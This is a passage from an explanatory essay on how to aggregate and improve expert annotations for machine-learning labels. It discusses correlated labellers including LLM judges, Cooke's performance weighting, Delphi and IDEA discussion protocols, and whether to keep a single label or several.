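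Labelling thousands more scans would not help, because the pattern of agreement would stay the same, but a few facts from outside the panel could show who is more reliable. A is right on 95 of the 110 disputed scans, so if the hospital had biopsy results for ten of them, eight or nine would probably support A.

Combining expert labels well requires knowing whether the experts tend to make the same mistakes, as well as how often each one is wrong. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI models as labellers, two of which share much of their training data and prompts. A method that treats the three as independent chooses the wrong label even with the correct error rates, because it counts the two similar models as separate evidence.

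Medical statisticians have the same problem with diagnostic tests that work in similar ways. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring the connection between such tests can bias estimates of both their accuracy and how common the disease is. Statisticians can include shared errors in their models, but *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concludes that how they represent these errors also matters. The most common models of this kind are also difficult to implement, according to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026).

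Labellers may agree because they are right or because they share a bias. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI models, estimates the chance that the current label is correct together with the chance of a shared bias, and updates both as new judgements arrive. This is a sensible way to avoid false confidence, but agreement alone still can't show which explanation is right.

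The method has other requirements besides independence. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that at least three informative annotators are needed if their answers are the only evidence, and notes that the repeated steps may stop before they reach the best solution. The method must also assume that the experts are mostly better than chance, because the pattern of agreement would be identical if every expert gave the opposite of their usual answer.

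Some judgements have no clear criterion. *DAiSEE* (2016) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine labels of how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated people looked in video clips, and treated the results as the ground truth. The method can find the label that best explains the annotators' answers, but that label may still be wrong, because a person who looked bored may have been concentrating.

### Weighting experts by known answers

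Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, tests experts on questions from their own field whose answers the researchers know or will soon find out. For example, volcanologists asked how much ash a volcano might produce would first estimate 20 quantities from past eruptions. For each one, they would give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

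The method scores experts on their calibration and on how informative their ranges are. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true value about 18 times in 20. If an expert's ranges contain it only 10 times, the calibration score is close to zero, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly on fewer than one in 100,000 sets of 20 questions. Two other experts might both get 18, one with narrow ranges and the other with ranges too wide to be much use. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, so the expert with narrow, accurate ranges gets the most weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get none.

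Researchers disagree about whether performance weights are better than equal weights. Hanea, McBride and colleagues explain in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that equal weights often do well compared with more sophisticated methods and need no justification. Opponents of performance weights also argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. This is a real concern with 20 questions, because an expert whose ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time still has about a one in nine chance of getting at least 17 right.

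In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using some of the questions with known answers and held back the rest to check the results. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that combined calibration and informativeness. This advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted estimates were much more informative than the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated.

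This is good evidence for using the method when a decision needs a precise estimate, though Cooke was testing his own method. Someone who mainly wants a range that contains the truth may prefer equal weights. There is less reason to weight experts by self-ratings, colleagues' ratings or citation counts, and Hanea and colleagues cite research against using any of the three.

Developers can judge how much weight to give an expert's labels by including cases with known answers, such as scans that a hospital has already checked with biopsies. These cases have to resemble the rest. A radiologist who spots every large tumour may still miss small ones, so developers who tested only with large tumours would give that radiologist's other labels too much weight.

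### Changing the task

Good experts sometimes give poor labels because they were asked the wrong question. Asking narrower questions and combining the answers with a formula can help. The overall severity ratings from Einhorn's pathologists did not predict survival, but a regression on the individual features they had recorded did. Narrower questions can also interfere with an expert's judgement. In the study of skin diseases that Larrick and Feiler describe, a list of features helped trainees but made family doctors and dermatologists less accurate.

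Other changes give experts more to work with:

- *A rubric* defines what each score means. The definitions have to cover every case, or experts will fill the gaps in different ways.
- *Reference cases* show what a definition looks like in practice. A guide could include photographs of deposits just inside and just outside the permitted distance from the centre of the eye.
- *More information about the case* helps when experts are guessing at missing facts, as when a radiologist has to read a mammogram without the patient's earlier ones.
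- *Feedback during labelling* can correct a mistake before it spreads through thousands of labels.

Feedback should explain how the cues relate to the criterion, because people learn little from seeing outcomes one at a time in an uncertain task. It should also be based on something more reliable than the project leader's opinion, or the experts will quickly learn the leader's mistakes.

#### Discussing disputed cases

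Discussion can bring out a detail that only one expert noticed, but it can also make people conform. The Delphi method tries to prevent conformity by keeping experts apart while they answer anonymously, see the group's answers, and answer again over several rounds. Hanea and colleagues report that accuracy can improve from round to round but isn't guaranteed to, and that experts whose answers converge don't necessarily become more accurate.

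Suppose three ecologists estimate that a reef has 20, 25 and 60 species of coral, and the true number is 60. After seeing each other's answers, they change their estimates to 25, 25 and 35. They now agree much more closely, but their average has fallen from 35 to about 28. If the third ecologist had explained that the other two had missed the species that live in deeper water, the average might have risen instead. Experts seem to need each other's reasons, as well as their numbers, to improve their estimates.

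The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines discussion with private judgement. Experts first answer alone, then see one another's answers and discuss the evidence and any words they have interpreted differently. They then answer again anonymously, and the researchers combine these second answers mathematically. Experts need not reach a consensus, so anyone unconvinced can keep their first estimate. The protocol could suit disputed labels, though it takes much more of the experts' time than a vote.

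### More agreement, less accuracy

A new rubric can make experts agree more often but judge less accurately. Suppose three radiologists are each right on 80% of scans and their errors are independent, so any two agree on 68% of scans. The project leader then tells them to label every spot above a certain size as cancer, a rule that is right on 75% of scans. If they all apply it the same way, they will agree on every scan, but their accuracy will fall to 75%.

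| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two radiologists | 68% | 100% |
| Accuracy of one radiologist | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 90% | 75% |

The majority vote loses three times as much accuracy as each radiologist because the rule replaces random errors, which voting can remove, with errors that all three share. Judged by agreement alone, the labels would appear to have become perfect.

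*Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in education research. If annotators count a student as engaged only when the student raises a hand, they will agree closely but miss students who are quietly paying attention. Broad ratings that require interpretation, such as how well a tutor supports a student's thinking, are often more closely related to learning than simple counts, but annotators find it harder to agree on them.

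A low agreement score can be equally misleading. Thomas and colleagues mention research on classroom videos in which annotators gave the same label more than 90% of the time but had low kappas. They mostly agreed about what had happened but marked slightly different start and end times. More training would have helped little, because the problem was largely in how the researchers scored agreement.

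Coarser labels can also raise a model's score without making it more useful. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a model that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. The researchers then merged the types into five, and a new model scored 92%. The old model had made 26 errors in every 100 classifications. If 18 of those had confused types that the researchers later merged, it could also have scored 92% on the new labels. Whether five types are enough depends on the mission. If one kind of sand traps a rover's wheels and another doesn't, the planners need labels that distinguish them.

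Most of the recent evidence on rubrics concerns agreement, and it is not very encouraging. The physicians in HealthBench (2025) often disagreed even about narrow criteria, and the psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues (2026) agreed poorly despite a shared rubric and joint practice. Neither study had a comparison group working without a rubric, so the rubrics may still have helped. The studies also don't show how rubrics affect accuracy, because nobody knew which replies would have helped a patient. Thomas and colleagues propose checking labels against later results, such as how much students learn, but they don't test whether this produces better labels.

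A fair test would randomly assign half the experts to the old instructions and half to the new ones, and have both groups label cases with known outcomes. If the experts with the new instructions agreed more often but were no more accurate, the instructions would have led them to make the same mistakes.

### One label or several?

Suppose two of three experts say a scan shows cancer. A developer can record "cancer", record that two thirds of the experts said so, or keep each expert's label separate and train a model of each expert.

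A single label makes sense when there is one right answer. A patient either has cancer or doesn't, and a second look may show that one expert missed something, as in the retinopathy study. A single label also makes sense when a test needs an answer key or a doctor has to decide whether to treat. With only three experts, recording the share of votes adds limited information, because a two-to-one split could easily occur whether half of all radiologists would call the scan cancer or nine in ten would.

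But a single label can hide uncertainty that someone will later need to know about. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a widely used dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its compilers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and did not record which ones they were. This is a sensible precaution for someone choosing what to eat. But a researcher who wants to know which features make a mushroom poisonous will be misled by any harmless ones in that class, and has no way to remove them.

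Even the share of votes loses information about who holds which view. Suppose one psychiatrist approves a chatbot's reply only if it suggests professional help, and another only if it tells the user they are talking to an AI. A reply that does only one of these would get one vote out of two, whichever one it does, so a model trained on vote shares would treat both kinds of reply alike. Modelling each psychiatrist separately would preserve the difference, and could also show the developer that a reply that did both would satisfy both psychiatrists.

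Keeping the labels separate matters more when a dataset is small. Jafari and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialist field. Three experts might supply all of them, so one expert's habits could noticeably change what the model does.

Keeping experts' disagreements in the data also causes problems. A separate model of each expert needs plenty of labels from that expert, and it may learn the expert's lapses as if they were considered views. Vote shares are also easy to misread as probabilities. For example, radiologists might often miss cancers but almost never raise false alarms, with errors that are independent of each other. If three out of five of them then call a shadow cancer, it is almost certainly cancer, even though the vote share is only 60%.

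#### Would more information settle the dispute?

The best way to decide whether a case should have a single label is to ask whether the experts would still disagree if they knew everything relevant about it. If a biopsy would settle the argument, they disagree about a fact, and the developer should aim for a single correct label. The developer can record how uncertain the label is until the biopsy result is available. If the experts would still disagree after seeing all the facts, they are applying different standards, and a developer who used a single label would impose one standard without saying so.

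The developer first needs to rule out lapses by showing the experts some of the cases again. An expert who gives a different answer the second time may have no settled view to preserve. Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving disagreement, but without repeated ratings, some of the disagreement a model preserves could be random error.

Many disputes are partly about facts and partly about standards. Thomas and colleagues describe a tutor's hint that one teacher would call good support and another would call giving away the answer. Researchers could test whether students who get such hints can solve the next problem alone. If they can't, the first teacher may change their mind. But the teachers might accept the same results and still disagree about how much a student's independence matters compared with finishing the exercise. Separating the two questions lets the developer give the factual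 question a single label and keep the teachers' different answers to the question about standards.

Sometimes the information that would settle a dispute between experts doesn't exist. For example, nobody can observe how a patient would have fared with a different treatment. In such cases, labelling the answer as uncertain is better than treating the disagreement as a difference in values.

### Choosing a remedy

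Some expert labels aren't worth trying to improve. If neither experts nor the best formulas can predict an outcome from the available cues, averaging more opinions will make the labels steadier but not much more accurate. Developers can still use these labels to study what experts believe, but they shouldn't train a model on them as facts about the outcome. It would be more useful to collect better cues or, where the outcome is at least somewhat predictable, to use labels that record what actually happened.

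| Why the labels are unreliable | How to find out | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have lapses | Their answers change when they see the same case again | Average several independent judgements |
| Some experts are much better than others | They differ on similar cases with known answers | Give the better ones more weight |
| Experts share a mistake | They agree with each other but not with known answers | Use test results or outcomes; more opinions won't help |
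| The question is unclear | Experts explain the same term or score differently | Rewrite the rubric and add reference cases, then check accuracy as well as agreement |
| Experts lack facts about the case | They agree once they have the facts | Supply the facts, or mark the label as uncertain |
| Experts apply different standards | They repeat their own answers and still disagree when they have the same facts | Keep their labels separate, or choose a standard openly |
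| The cues don't predict the outcome | Experts and well-tested formulas both do little better than the average rate | Don't use the labels to predict the outcome |
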